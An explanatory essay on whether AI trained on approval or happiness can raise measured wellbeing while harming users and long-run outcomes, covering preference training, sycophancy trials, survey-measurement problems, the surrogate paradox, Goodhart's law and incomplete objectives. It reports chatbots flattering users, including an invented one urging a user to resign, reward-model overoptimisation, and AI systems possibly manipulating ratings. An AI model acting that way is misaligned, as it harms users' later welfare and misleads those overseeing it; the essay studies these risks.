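# Can an AI that optimises for human happiness and approval raise measured welfare while making long-run outcomes worse?

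## What is measured, and what counts as the long run

Developers train many chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, partly on records of which answers people liked, so that the chatbots produce more answers of that kind. A developer could also design a system to pursue happiness directly, by having it estimate how pleasant people would find the results of each possible action. Psychologists, philosophers and AI safety researchers have asked whether either kind of system could bring real gains on the usual measures of wellbeing and still leave its users, or the society around them, worse off. The answer depends a good deal on what they measure and how long they wait before measuring again.

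In an invented case, a woman who has worked at a shipping firm for eight years quarrels with her manager and describes the quarrel to a chatbot that evening. The chatbot replies that the manager is to blame and that resigning is the brave choice. She clicks the thumbs-up, feels better than she has all week, and resigns on Monday. A year later she earns less in a job she likes no better, has lost touch with the colleagues she used to eat lunch with, and has learned that the manager was about to retire when she resigned.

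Milder versions of this happen. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found users who had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it ("it wasn't me", as some put it). Transcripts seldom show what people did afterwards, so the study mostly counts conversations that could lead to such an outcome and does not measure how often they do.

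### Approval, mood, satisfaction and welfare

The woman's thumbs-up is an approval signal, which is any record that a person liked an AI's output, such as a rating or a choice between two answers. Her good evening is an example of momentary affect, which is how good or bad a person feels when asked. A survey would more likely have measured her life satisfaction, which is a person's overall rating of their life, usually on a scale from 0 to 10.

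In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, welfare means how well a life is going for the person who lives it. A user's later welfare is how well her life goes in the weeks to years after she used the chatbot. The long-run trajectory is how well society or humanity fares over decades and centuries.

In ordinary life, one of these can be high while another is low. A taxpayer gives top marks to a correct calculation that he owes four thousand pounds, and feels dreadful. A student in exam month is tense nearly every time anyone asks, but still rates her life at 8. A man whose wife is deceiving him may rate his life at 9, though many people would say it is going less well than he thinks. A town can live comfortably for forty years on groundwater that its residents' grandchildren will have to do without.

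Even approval depends on when somebody asks for it. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, take over their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. But when the transcript showed that a user's judgements or actions had already been distorted, the thumbs-up rate was below average. People who rate chatbot answers are volunteers, so the figures may not hold for users in general. Still, the pattern is consistent with users approving of a conversation before its consequences and regretting it afterwards.

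The measures are still useful. The essay *Against maximizing happiness* likens pleasure and pain to school grades, which track learning reasonably well until teachers and pupils start working for the grades. A measure that people optimise in place of what matters is called a proxy.

### What counts as a loss

Whether the deceived husband has lost anything depends on what welfare is. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of welfare into three kinds, and philosophers still use roughly his division.

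Hedonism holds that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham's simple version counts only how intense an experience is and how long it lasts, so a loss is a smaller total over the whole life. A small but lasting drop in mood can therefore outweigh a cheerful evening. The AI safety textbook section *Happiness* repeats an estimate by the psychologist Paul Bloom: if the felt present lasts about three seconds, a seventy-year life has about half a billion waking moments. On that count, a pleasant three-hour evening contains 3,600 moments, and the year after it, at sixteen waking hours a day, contains about seven million. A drop in mood one two-thousandth the size of the evening's lift would cancel the lift if it lasted all year, and no survey could detect a drop that small. A hedonist sees no loss at all in a deception that nobody discovers and that never spoils anyone's mood.

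Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Parfit discusses a version that counts only desires about one's own life. On that version, the husband does lose if he wants not to be deceived, whether or not he ever finds out.

Simply adding up satisfied desires gives odd results, though. Parfit imagines a drug that causes a very strong desire for another injection every morning, with a lifetime supply guaranteed. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful. The addict satisfies a strong desire every day, so the sum keeps rising, but almost anyone would refuse the first injection or regret having taken it. Parfit concluded that the more plausible desire theories count only global preferences, which are preferences about one's life as a whole or some large part of it. A product that creates desires and then satisfies them could greatly raise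 the sum while giving people lives they would prefer not to have.

Objective list theories hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent among the goods, and deception and manipulation among the bads. *Happiness* discusses another plausible good, autonomy, which is the ability to shape and plan one's own life. On this view, a person can suffer a loss they neither feel nor mind, such as never developing a talent because they never needed it.

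A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that studies wellbeing, argues that life satisfaction surveys are not neutral between these theories, because treating life satisfaction as welfare itself amounts to holding the global version of the desire theory. If that is right, a researcher who reports a rise in life satisfaction from 6 to 7 as a gain in welfare is assuming that theory. A hedonist would want to know how the person's days felt, and an objective list theorist would want to know what those days contained.

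The choice of theory hardly matters for the woman who resigned. Her year was probably less pleasant than it would otherwise have been, it went against what she wanted for herself, and she lost friendships because of it. The theories differ on people who stay content.

### How preference training works

Preference training means adjusting a model so that it produces answers people rate higher. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text how to continue a passage. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a procedure in which the model generates two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, developers fit a second program, the reward model, which assigns a numerical score $r$ to any answer. They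 usually assume that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, so equal scores give 50 per cent and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. Then they adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now also use other material, such as examples generated from written principles, but according to Sharma and colleagues, human feedback remains central and most of the data records short-term preferences. Such a dataset could include the woman's thumbs-up, but it could include how her following year went only if somebody went back and asked her.

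### Three claims that need different evidence

The worry that an AI could please people and leave them worse off covers three separate claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

People who talk about worse long-run outcomes most often mean that the same person gains now and loses later. To test this, researchers must randomly assign people to use the system or an alternative, and measure the same people both during use and afterwards. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) came close in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Their three-week trial with 1,364 US adults included a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed whatever view the user held, and a neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations, but rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions lower, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a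 7-point scale.

That is a small difference on a measure the researchers had registered as exploratory, and they found no difference in affective wellbeing, meaning people's general mood. The result also covers only three weeks. The researchers point out that it is still unknown whether the gap widens or levels off over a year of use.

A different claim is that each user gains while people collectively lose. Someone who confides in a chatbot instead of phoning a friend may have an easier evening, but the friend loses a phone call. Let $b$ be what a user gains, and let $c$ be what each person loses if everyone else uses a chatbot. When a share $s$ of other people use one, a user's welfare changes by $b-cs$ and a non-user's by $-cs$. A trial that randomly assigns individuals measures the difference between these, $b$, which is a gain however large $c$ is. But if everyone uses a chatbot, each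 person's welfare changes by $b-c$, which is a loss whenever $c$ is larger than $b$.

The usual trial, however well run, therefore cannot detect this kind of loss. Researchers would have to assign whole schools or towns, or compare places that adopted early with places that adopted late. Ibrahim and colleagues reasonably argue that small effects could add up across hundreds of millions of users, but those effects are losses to the users themselves. Their argument supports the claim about the same person losing later. It doesn't show that people can each gain individually and still lose as a group.

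The third claim is that people stay content while the long-run trajectory worsens. Surveys of mood and life satisfaction can't settle this, because the scores would stay high if the claim were true. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early version of the worry in 2019, when he warned about a society getting what it can measure. Sharma and colleagues summarise another version, the "gradual disempowerment" scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, in which AI systems displace people from their roles in the economy and culture. As the economy and culture come to depend less on people, people lose the ability to steer them.

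Evidence about long-run outcomes would have to come from something other than people's feelings. The Gradient essay *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* says that institutions such as education, government and markets secure wellbeing over years and decades. One could ask whether those institutions still change when people want them to, who makes the decisions inside them, and how hard a bad change would be to undo. No experiment runs for a century, so much of the case will always rest on argument and historical comparison.

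The claim that long-run outcomes get worse also depends on a theory of welfare. If people and their descendants are content, a hedonist will ask what has gone wrong. Anyone who makes the claim has to reply either that the contentment will eventually end or that something besides contentment matters.

### Fading gains, opportunity costs and harms

Suppose a trial finds that people feel better after talking to a chatbot, but a month later are doing no better, or slightly worse, than a comparison group. That result could mean any of three things, depending on who is in the comparison group.

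A gain in wellbeing may simply fade. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk with GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Conversations about hobbies raised wellbeing, but it was back to roughly its starting level two to three weeks later. This fading leaves nobody worse off, and is mostly a problem for developers, who may treat the first week's ratings as a forecast. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that short-term preferences overestimate how much people will go on approving of chatbots built to seek a relationship with them.

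An opportunity cost is different from harm. The person ends up no worse off than if they had left the time empty, but worse off than if they had spent it on something better. The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows how easy it is to confuse the two. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to discuss either emotional matters or politics with a chatbot on weekdays for four weeks. The emotional group finished with slightly worse emotional health than the politics group, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread between people), which on its own looks like harm. But the researchers also had a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, at the start of the month. Compared with that group, the people who discussed their feelings were no different, while those who discussed politics had improved by 0.09 standard deviations. This suggests that the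 emotional conversations did no harm but took up time in which something else would have helped. This interpretation is tentative, because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the one-conversation study and the month-long one.

Harm means that the person ends up worse off than they would have been with no chatbot and nothing in its place. The drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found may be harm, but they report it relative to people who used a neutral chatbot. To call it harm, we would want answers to the same questions from people who used no chatbot.

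The distinction between a fading gain, an opportunity cost and a harm affects what anyone should do about the result. A fading gain is no reason to take a chatbot away from someone who enjoys it. An opportunity cost depends on what else the person would have done. It may be zero for someone housebound with nobody to phone, and large for a teenager who would otherwise have been out with friends. Harm is a reason to change the product even for users who had nothing better to do.

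## How a wellbeing score can rise when lives do not improve

Suppose researchers had surveyed the woman who resigned, once before the quarrel and once a year later, and her life satisfaction had risen from 6 to 7. The rise may mean that her life improved, but her answer also depends on what she compares her life with. If the researchers averaged her score with other people's, the result would also depend on who else answered.

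### The main instruments

Most large surveys use a single question, such as "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", which people answer with a whole number from 0 to 10. In a version by the psychologist Hadley Cantril, they imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom, and choose a step. Neither version specifies a time period. As *The econometrics of happiness* (2018) points out, respondents have to decide which parts of life count and by what standard, and then turn their judgement into a number on a somewhat arbitrary scale. People less comfortable with numbers probably simplify the scale, for example by using only 0, 5 and 10.

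WHO-5, a questionnaire from the World Health Organization, covers the past two weeks. People rate five statements, including one about feeling cheerful and one about waking up rested, from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). Researchers add up the ratings and multiply the total by 4 to get a score from 0 to 100.

Experience sampling comes closest to measuring momentary affect. A phone prompts people several times a day to rate how they feel right then, and researchers average the ratings. This is expensive and intrusive, so some researchers instead have people divide the previous day into episodes and rate each one from memory.

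One wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. A programme that raises the life satisfaction of 200 people by half a point for two years produces 200 WELLBYs. Prati and Senik (2026) note in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* that UK government guidance encourages officials to assess policies by their effect on life satisfaction. Adding points this way only makes sense if a point is worth the same for different people, in different years, and at the top and bottom of the scale.

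### When people change how they use the scale

Suppose a person's wellbeing has an exact value that researchers can't see. She answers 7 if it is at least 6.5, and 6 if it is lower. In January it is 6.2, so she answers 6. By June it has fallen to 5.9, but her standard for a 7 has fallen further, to 5.8, so she answers 7 even though she is worse off.

On the ladder question, people place their lives between the worst and the best they think possible. If someone comes to see a life she used to rate 8 as the best possible, while the bottom stays at 0, then a life she used to rate 6 now gets 6 ÷ 0.8, or 7.5. Prati and Senik call this kind of change rescaling.

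Prati and Senik estimate how far people's use of a satisfaction scale has shifted by comparing how satisfied people now say they were in the past with the answers people gave at the time. In Ukraine, average life satisfaction was the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as it had been in 2018. But when Ukrainians in 2023 looked back five years, they rated their earlier lives much higher than people had in 2018. If rescaling explains the gap, underlying satisfaction had fallen by about two steps on the 2018 scale. In France, reported satisfaction in the lockdown year of 2020 was among the highest on record, but correcting for rescaling turns that year into one of decline.

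A rival explanation is that Ukrainians adapted by coming to want less, and so really did feel about as satisfied as before. Prati and Senik acknowledge that both explanations fit the survey answers and that nobody has managed to separate them. Both probably play some part.

A chatbot could plausibly change how its users answer wellbeing questions. Someone who spends a year confiding mainly in a chatbot might come to expect less of friendship, and so rate the same lonely week higher. Nobody has shown that this happens, but a randomised trial wouldn't rule it out. According to *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022), researchers can learn about causes from such answers if differences in how people use the scale are unrelated to the factor under study. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but the chatbot could still change one group's standards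 afterwards.

The standards people use to rate their wellbeing can also rise, which would make a lasting gain look like one that fades. This is unlikely to explain why the benefit of the hobby conversations that Luettgau and colleagues studied had gone within two to three weeks, because Prati and Senik treat such rescaling over two weeks as negligible.

### Remembered and experienced happiness

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished how people feel during an experience from how they judge it afterwards. In one experiment, he and his colleagues had volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the volunteers did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about a degree, which still hurt, but less. When asked which trial they would repeat, most chose the longer one, even though it involved more pain overall. Kahneman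 concluded that people's memory of an experience depends heavily on its most intense moment and its ending, and very little on how long it lasted.

A user might remember a conversation with a chatbot fondly because it ended with warm words, even if most of it upset her. The WHO-5 wellbeing questionnaire relies on such memories from the past two weeks. Experience sampling avoids this problem by asking people how they feel in the moment, but it leaves out how they judge their lives on reflection, which matters on some theories of welfare.

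Memory also affects the correction for rescaling. When Americans were asked to recall a rating they had given two weeks earlier, their answers were 0.12 points too low on average, and Prati and Senik assume that this error stays the same over longer periods. But their earlier work (Prati and Senik, 2022) found that happy people overstate how much their lives have improved, while unhappy people overstate how much theirs have got worse. People living through a war may well overstate their decline too, in which case faulty memory explains part of the two-step fall in Ukraine.

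### Can anyone rank groups by average happiness?

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argued that survey answers almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average. "Very happy" ranks above "pretty happy", but the answers don't show how far above. Suppose everyone in one group answers 6, while in another group half answer 4 and half answer 9. The second group has the higher average, 6.5 to 6. But if the gap in happiness between 4 and 6 is twice as wide as the numbers suggest, 4 should count as 2, and the second group's average drops to 5.5, below the first group's.

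The argument also covers cases where one group looks better whichever way one labels the answers. In an example from an earlier draft, Bond and Lang (2016) give these figures:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Group B has more people in the top category and fewer in the bottom one, but each category covers a range of happiness. If happiness follows a bell curve in each group, and the boundaries between the three answers are at 0 and 1, these shares imply a mean $\mu$ of 0.50 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.59 for group A, and 0.60 and 0.68 for group B. Group B is happier on average, but its happiness varies more, so its unhappiest members are worse off than group A's.

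Replacing every happiness level $X$ with $-e^{-cX}$, where $c$ is a positive number, keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the differences among unhappy people. Each group's mean becomes $-e^{-c\mu+c^2\sigma^2/2}$. With $c=2$, the means are −0.74 for group A and −0.76 for group B, so group A is now happier on average. In the 2019 paper, Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research using transformations they considered plausible.

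One reply is that satisfaction ratings predict what people do. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, the UK and Australia. The less satisfied people were with their home, partner, job or health, the more likely they were to move, separate, change jobs or go to hospital the following year. In nine of twelve comparisons, a single satisfaction rating predicted these events better than a set of economic and social variables, though often by a small margin. The chance of leaving also fell by roughly equal amounts with each extra point of satisfaction, as one would expect if people space the points evenly.

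This shows that the answers contain information, which Bond and Lang never denied. They had already pointed out that school test scores predict earnings, though no one thinks each mark represents an equal amount of learning. The near-straight line is better evidence, but it shows that the points are evenly spaced only if each equal increase in unhappiness with a job raises the chance of quitting by the same amount.

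A paper from the Happier Lives Institute objects that the reversals rest on assumptions about how people report happiness, and that there are good reasons to reject those assumptions. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025, revised June 2026), Kaiser and Lepinteur tested how people report happiness. They asked 1,127 American and British adults to answer the life satisfaction question and then place the numbers 0 to 10 along a line to show how far apart they had taken them to be. They scored the spacing from 0, for even steps, to 1, for a single step covering the whole range. Among people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average score was 0.17, and about a third said they had meant the steps to be equal.

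Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers. For about 60 per cent of them, some relabelling could reverse the direction of the estimate. When relabellings could be no more uneven than their respondents' average, the figure was about 25 per cent overall and close to zero for the statistically significant results on which the papers based their conclusions. They also found that a continuous scale, which captures the range hidden inside each category, gave almost the same results as whole numbers.

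If a well-run trial finds a clear gain in life satisfaction, uneven steps between points on the scale are unlikely to have turned a loss into a gain. Researchers can check this by comparing the share of each group that answers above 0, above 1, and so on up the scale. If the chatbot group has the larger share at every point, no relabelling that keeps the answers in order can put it behind. The size of a gain is much less certain. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that estimates of how bad unemployment is, relative to a loss of income, vary substantially under plausible relabellings, and WELLBY calculations depend on such comparisons.

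Scores are also hard to compare between people, because one person's 6 may be another's 7. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) used questions that have the same objective answer for everyone, so that differences in the ratings reveal differences in how people use the scale. They found substantial differences among about 3,350 online workers, and these varied with demographic characteristics. This is a bigger problem for ranking countries than for a trial that follows the same people over time.

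### Averages can hide severe harm

Suppose that out of 100 chatbot users, 99 gain 0.1 points of life satisfaction and one falls from 7 to 2. The gains add up to 9.9 and the loss is 5, so the mean rises by 0.049. If the changes last a year, the chatbot has produced 4.9 WELLBYs. At the same rates, 10,000 out of a million users would lose five points each.

Somebody who thinks that only the total matters might accept this, but they would need to know about it first, and the mean alone doesn't show it. Relabelling the scale can't change which group has the higher median, because the middle person stays in the middle, but the median doesn't show the problem here either, since the median user is 0.1 points better off.

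The total may also be positive only because it treats every step on the scale as equal. Suppose the other 99 users are all at 7 or above, and each of the five steps between 7 and 2 is twice as large as the rest. The loss is then 10 against gains of 9.9, and the chatbot has done more harm than good. That scale scores only 0.11 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, which makes it more even than the one their average respondent used. Their finding that clear results rarely reverse therefore offers little reassurance when a tiny average gain combines many small gains with a few large losses.

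A trial with 1,000 users would include about ten people harmed this badly. Researchers could spot them by comparing how many people dropped by several points in the chatbot group and in the comparison group. A report that gives only the means would leave out these counts.

### People whose answers are missing

A company that surveys its current users hears only from people who stayed. If eight users rate their lives at 7 and two rate theirs at 3, the average is 6.2. If the two unhappy users quit, the average rises to 7, though nobody's life has changed.

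Trials also lose participants. In one of Prati and Senik's online panels, 1,502 people answered in 2023 and 1,005 remained in the analysis a year later. This does not bias the results if the people who left resemble those who stayed. But suppose the 1,005 had gained 0.2 points each and the other 497 had lost 0.5. The researchers would measure a gain even though the full group had become slightly worse off on average.

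Surveys of a product's users also miss everyone else, including friends the users no longer call. No survey can include future people or settle how much their happiness should count. The textbook section *Happiness* notes that anyone who builds an AI to promote wellbeing must make that decision.

### What the scores are still good for

Bond and Lang would rather measure important outcomes directly, and Lang told Medical Xpress (2019) that policymakers should look at suicide, longevity and illness. That is sensible advice for a whole country over decades, but most of these outcomes are too rare or too slow to show up in a month-long chatbot trial. A satisfaction question can detect a change within a few weeks, and low answers give some warning of what may follow. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships* describes a 2001 study in which people who rated their lives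 lower had a higher risk of suicide over the next twenty years.

Researchers can learn more from wellbeing ratings if they also ask people directly whether life has got better or worse, and investigate when the two disagree. In a British panel, Prati and Senik found that people's judgement of the past year correlated only modestly with the change in their ratings, at 0.34 (where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was higher, between 0.53 and 0.60, when they corrected the change for rescaling, but this is partly because the judgement and the corrected change both rely on how people remembered the year on the same day.

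Wellbeing scores are most useful for comparing randomly assigned groups over periods too short for people's standards to shift much, when researchers also follow up those who drop out. Even then, the link Kaiser and Oswald found between low satisfaction and leaving comes from people whose ratings no AI system was trying to raise. If a chatbot persuades someone to rate a bad job 7, the job has not improved, and the rating may no longer predict whether that person will quit.

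## The conditions under which a short-run gain goes with a later loss

People can feel better and report it accurately in a wellbeing score, yet whatever made them feel better can leave them worse off a year later. Statisticians have studied this problem mostly in medicine, where researchers often can't wait for the outcome that matters. A cancer trial may measure whether tumours shrink because counting deaths would take years. Tumour size is then a surrogate, an early measurement used to predict a later outcome.

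In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) described what they called the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate leads to a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. Knowing that both effects are positive is therefore not enough to predict whether the treatment helps.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

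After a heart attack, some people have extra, early heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives.

To find out, researchers recruited 2,309 heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), they first used a heart monitor to check whether one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) suppressed each patient's extra beats. One did in 1,727 patients (75 per cent), and the researchers randomly assigned only those patients to a drug or a placebo. Everyone in the main comparison had therefore already shown the improvement doctors hoped for.

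During follow-up, which averaged ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The researchers stopped both drugs and continued the trial with moricizine alone. In the final count, reported by NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent).

The comparison group took a placebo, so the drugs did harm, and the loss was not just a fading gain or an opportunity cost. If the researchers had checked only the heart monitors, they would have recorded a success in three patients out of four. The trial doesn't show how often surrogates are misleading, but it shows that a surrogate can be misleading even when it predicts death and the treatment clearly improves the surrogate.

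### Three routes to a later loss

VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, examined how the surrogate paradox arises. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists the three questions he proposed for anyone relying on a surrogate: whether the treatment also harms the outcome directly, whether the link between surrogate and outcome is confounded, and whether the people whose surrogate improves are different from those whose outcome depends on it.

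A direct harmful path means that the treatment also does damage that doesn't pass through the surrogate. In an invented example, a person's later welfare depends on how satisfied she is now and on how much unaided practice she gets at things she will need to do herself:

$$\text{later welfare} = 0.3 \times \text{satisfaction} + 0.6 \times \text{unaided practice}$$

An AI that writes her difficult emails raises her satisfaction by 0.5 and cuts her practice by 0.4. The added satisfaction raises her later welfare by 0.15 and the lost practice lowers it by 0.24, so she ends up 0.09 worse off than she would have been without the AI.

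Satisfaction still predicts later welfare in this example. If the AI affects everyone equally and two users have had the same amount of practice, the one who is one point more satisfied will do 0.3 better later. A company that compared its happy users with its unhappy ones could find that the happy ones do better later and wrongly conclude that making users happier had helped them.

In this example, the AI does harm only if practice falls by more than half as much as satisfaction rises. If it cut practice by 0.2, she would end up 0.03 better off.

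An opportunity cost of the same size would still leave her better off than if she had done nothing. If the AI left her practice unchanged, she would gain 0.15. But if an evening class would have raised her practice by 0.4 without affecting her satisfaction, she would have gained 0.24 from the class, which is 0.09 more.

Confounding means that something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, people in good jobs tend to be satisfied now and doing well five years later. But dissatisfaction also gives people a reason to leave a bad job, so a chatbot that makes someone feel better about a bad job may keep her in it.

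Suppose, for example, that later welfare equals job quality minus 0.2 × satisfaction, and that each extra point of satisfaction goes with half a point more job quality. In surveys, each extra point of satisfaction would then go with 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3, more later welfare. A chatbot that raises satisfaction by 0.5 without improving anyone's job would lower later welfare by 0.1, though researchers relying on the surveys might expect it to add 0.15.

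The paradox can also arise when the treatment improves the surrogate in one group of people but the outcome depends on the surrogate in another. Suppose 70 out of 100 users have plenty of friends. The chatbot raises their satisfaction by one point, which has no effect on their later welfare. The other 30 are lonely, and the chatbot lowers their satisfaction by one point. They go out less when they feel worse, so each point they lose lowers their later welfare by half a point. Across all 100 users, average satisfaction rises by 0.4 points, while average later welfare falls by 0.15.

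*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out conditions, from earlier work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule the paradox out:

- Higher values of the surrogate go with better outcomes.
- The treatment raises, or at least does not lower, the share of people above every level of the surrogate.
- Among people with the same value of the surrogate, those who had the treatment do at least as well as those who didn't.

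Researchers can check within a month-long trial whether satisfaction rose at every level, but they have to wait for the later outcome to check whether equally satisfied users and non-users do equally well. In the email example, if practice and satisfaction are otherwise unrelated, a user has had 0.4 less practice than an equally satisfied non-user and will do 0.24 worse.

### Goodhart's law

The surrogate paradox concerns a single treatment, but AI developers often compare many versions of a product and keep the one with the best score. This gives them more chances to choose a version that scores well without improving long-run outcomes. Preference training applies a similar selection within the model.

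In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The best-known version of Goodhart's law is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and starts giving marks for the number of questions. Students then ask questions that get in the way of learning.

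Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart happens because a proxy never matches the goal perfectly. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest are rarely the best players. If half the variation in chatbots' scores is luck, and both luck and quality follow bell curves, the top-scoring chatbot is still a good choice, but its quality will on average be only half as far above the mean as its score is.

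Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy and the goal were related. For example, some encouragement may help a nervous student finish an essay, but constant praise may stop her noticing that the essay is bad. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as a system is scaled up.

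Causal Goodhart is a form of confounding. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to give long answers high scores. Selecting for those scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent deliberately manipulates the proxy. A product team could do this by asking for a rating only after the chatbot has complimented the user. An AI system could also do it without anyone on the team intending it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged its own models too weak for this but considered it entirely plausible that later systems would manage it.

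The damage from optimising a proxy depends partly on how large the proxy's errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the measure $M$ equals the goal $G$ plus an error $\xi$. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. But if enormous errors are common enough, and more common than enormous values of the goal, a higher score goes with a lower value of the goal among the highest-scoring options. Picking the best-rated of many chatbots would be fairly safe if the errors in their ratings followed a bell curve, but dangerous if a few designs earned extreme ratings by, for example, making users infatuated with them.

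### When the objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI that optimises an objective that includes only some of the things people value. In the model, the world has $L$ attributes. People want more of every attribute, but limited resources prevent them from having unlimited amounts of all of them. A designer gives the AI an objective that covers fewer than $L$ attributes, and the AI gradually changes the world until the objective is as high as it can go.

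Their example is a system that recommends content on a website. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and the squares of their four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement quality are easier to measure than community wellbeing, so the designer tells the system to maximise those two. The table shows one possible path, with invented starting values and a minimum of 0 for each attribute.

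| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Community wellbeing | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early changes are worthwhile because the website starts with little revenue and can spare some community wellbeing. After the midpoint, each extra unit of revenue or engagement quality reduces the other two attributes by more than one unit combined, so the total falls while the objective keeps rising.

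Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. They also show that this becomes disastrous if, roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. In that case, for any level of value, however low, fully optimising any incomplete objective ends at or below that level, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The designer can't avoid this by choosing a different incomplete set of attributes or a different algorithm.

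The model makes some strong assumptions, including that giving up a little of one attribute always allows more of another. But many good things in life depend on each other. Someone who sleeps badly and has lost her friends is hard to keep cheerful, so an AI probably couldn't maximise her mood while ruining her sleep and her friendships.

The objective must also be completely unaffected by whatever it omits. That may be roughly true of a thumbs-up, but life satisfaction is broader and usually drops when people lose something important to them. An AI that maximised life satisfaction could therefore neglect less than one that maximised approval, but it could still neglect anything whose loss people won't feel until later.

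Another strong assumption is that the robot pursues the same objective until it can't increase that objective any further, but companies stop, respond to complaints and change their targets. The theorem doesn't give the point at which the losses begin, and that point may come late. In the website example, if revenue and engagement quality rise together after the midpoint while the other two fall together, the total stays above its starting value until the objective reaches about 13.4 out of a possible 14.1.

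Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that regularly updating the objective can guarantee improvement. This requires a robot that doesn't waste resources and that changes the world slowly enough for people to react. People must also be able to see the current state of the world and know which attributes matter most to them in that state. If a chatbot's effects take a year to appear, an update after one month would come too early to correct them.

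### Predicting later outcomes from several early measures

One response is to measure more things early on. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to combine several early measures into a prediction of a later outcome. Researchers first use a separate, older dataset to estimate how the early measures relate to the later outcome. They then predict each trial participant's later outcome from that participant's early measures, and compare the average prediction in the treated and untreated groups.

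In the email example, an index that included only satisfaction would predict a gain of 0.15. Adding unaided practice to the index changes the prediction to a loss of 0.09, which is correct.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment at four sites in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used the other three to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted later results. With six quarters of data from Riverside, their estimates came close to the programme's actual effects over nine years. Their estimate of the effect on employment had a standard error 35 per cent smaller than one based on the long-term results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares predictions from a surrogate index with a business's revenue over 18 months. After the first month, estimates of the treatment's effect from the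 index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. A policy that directly maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo.

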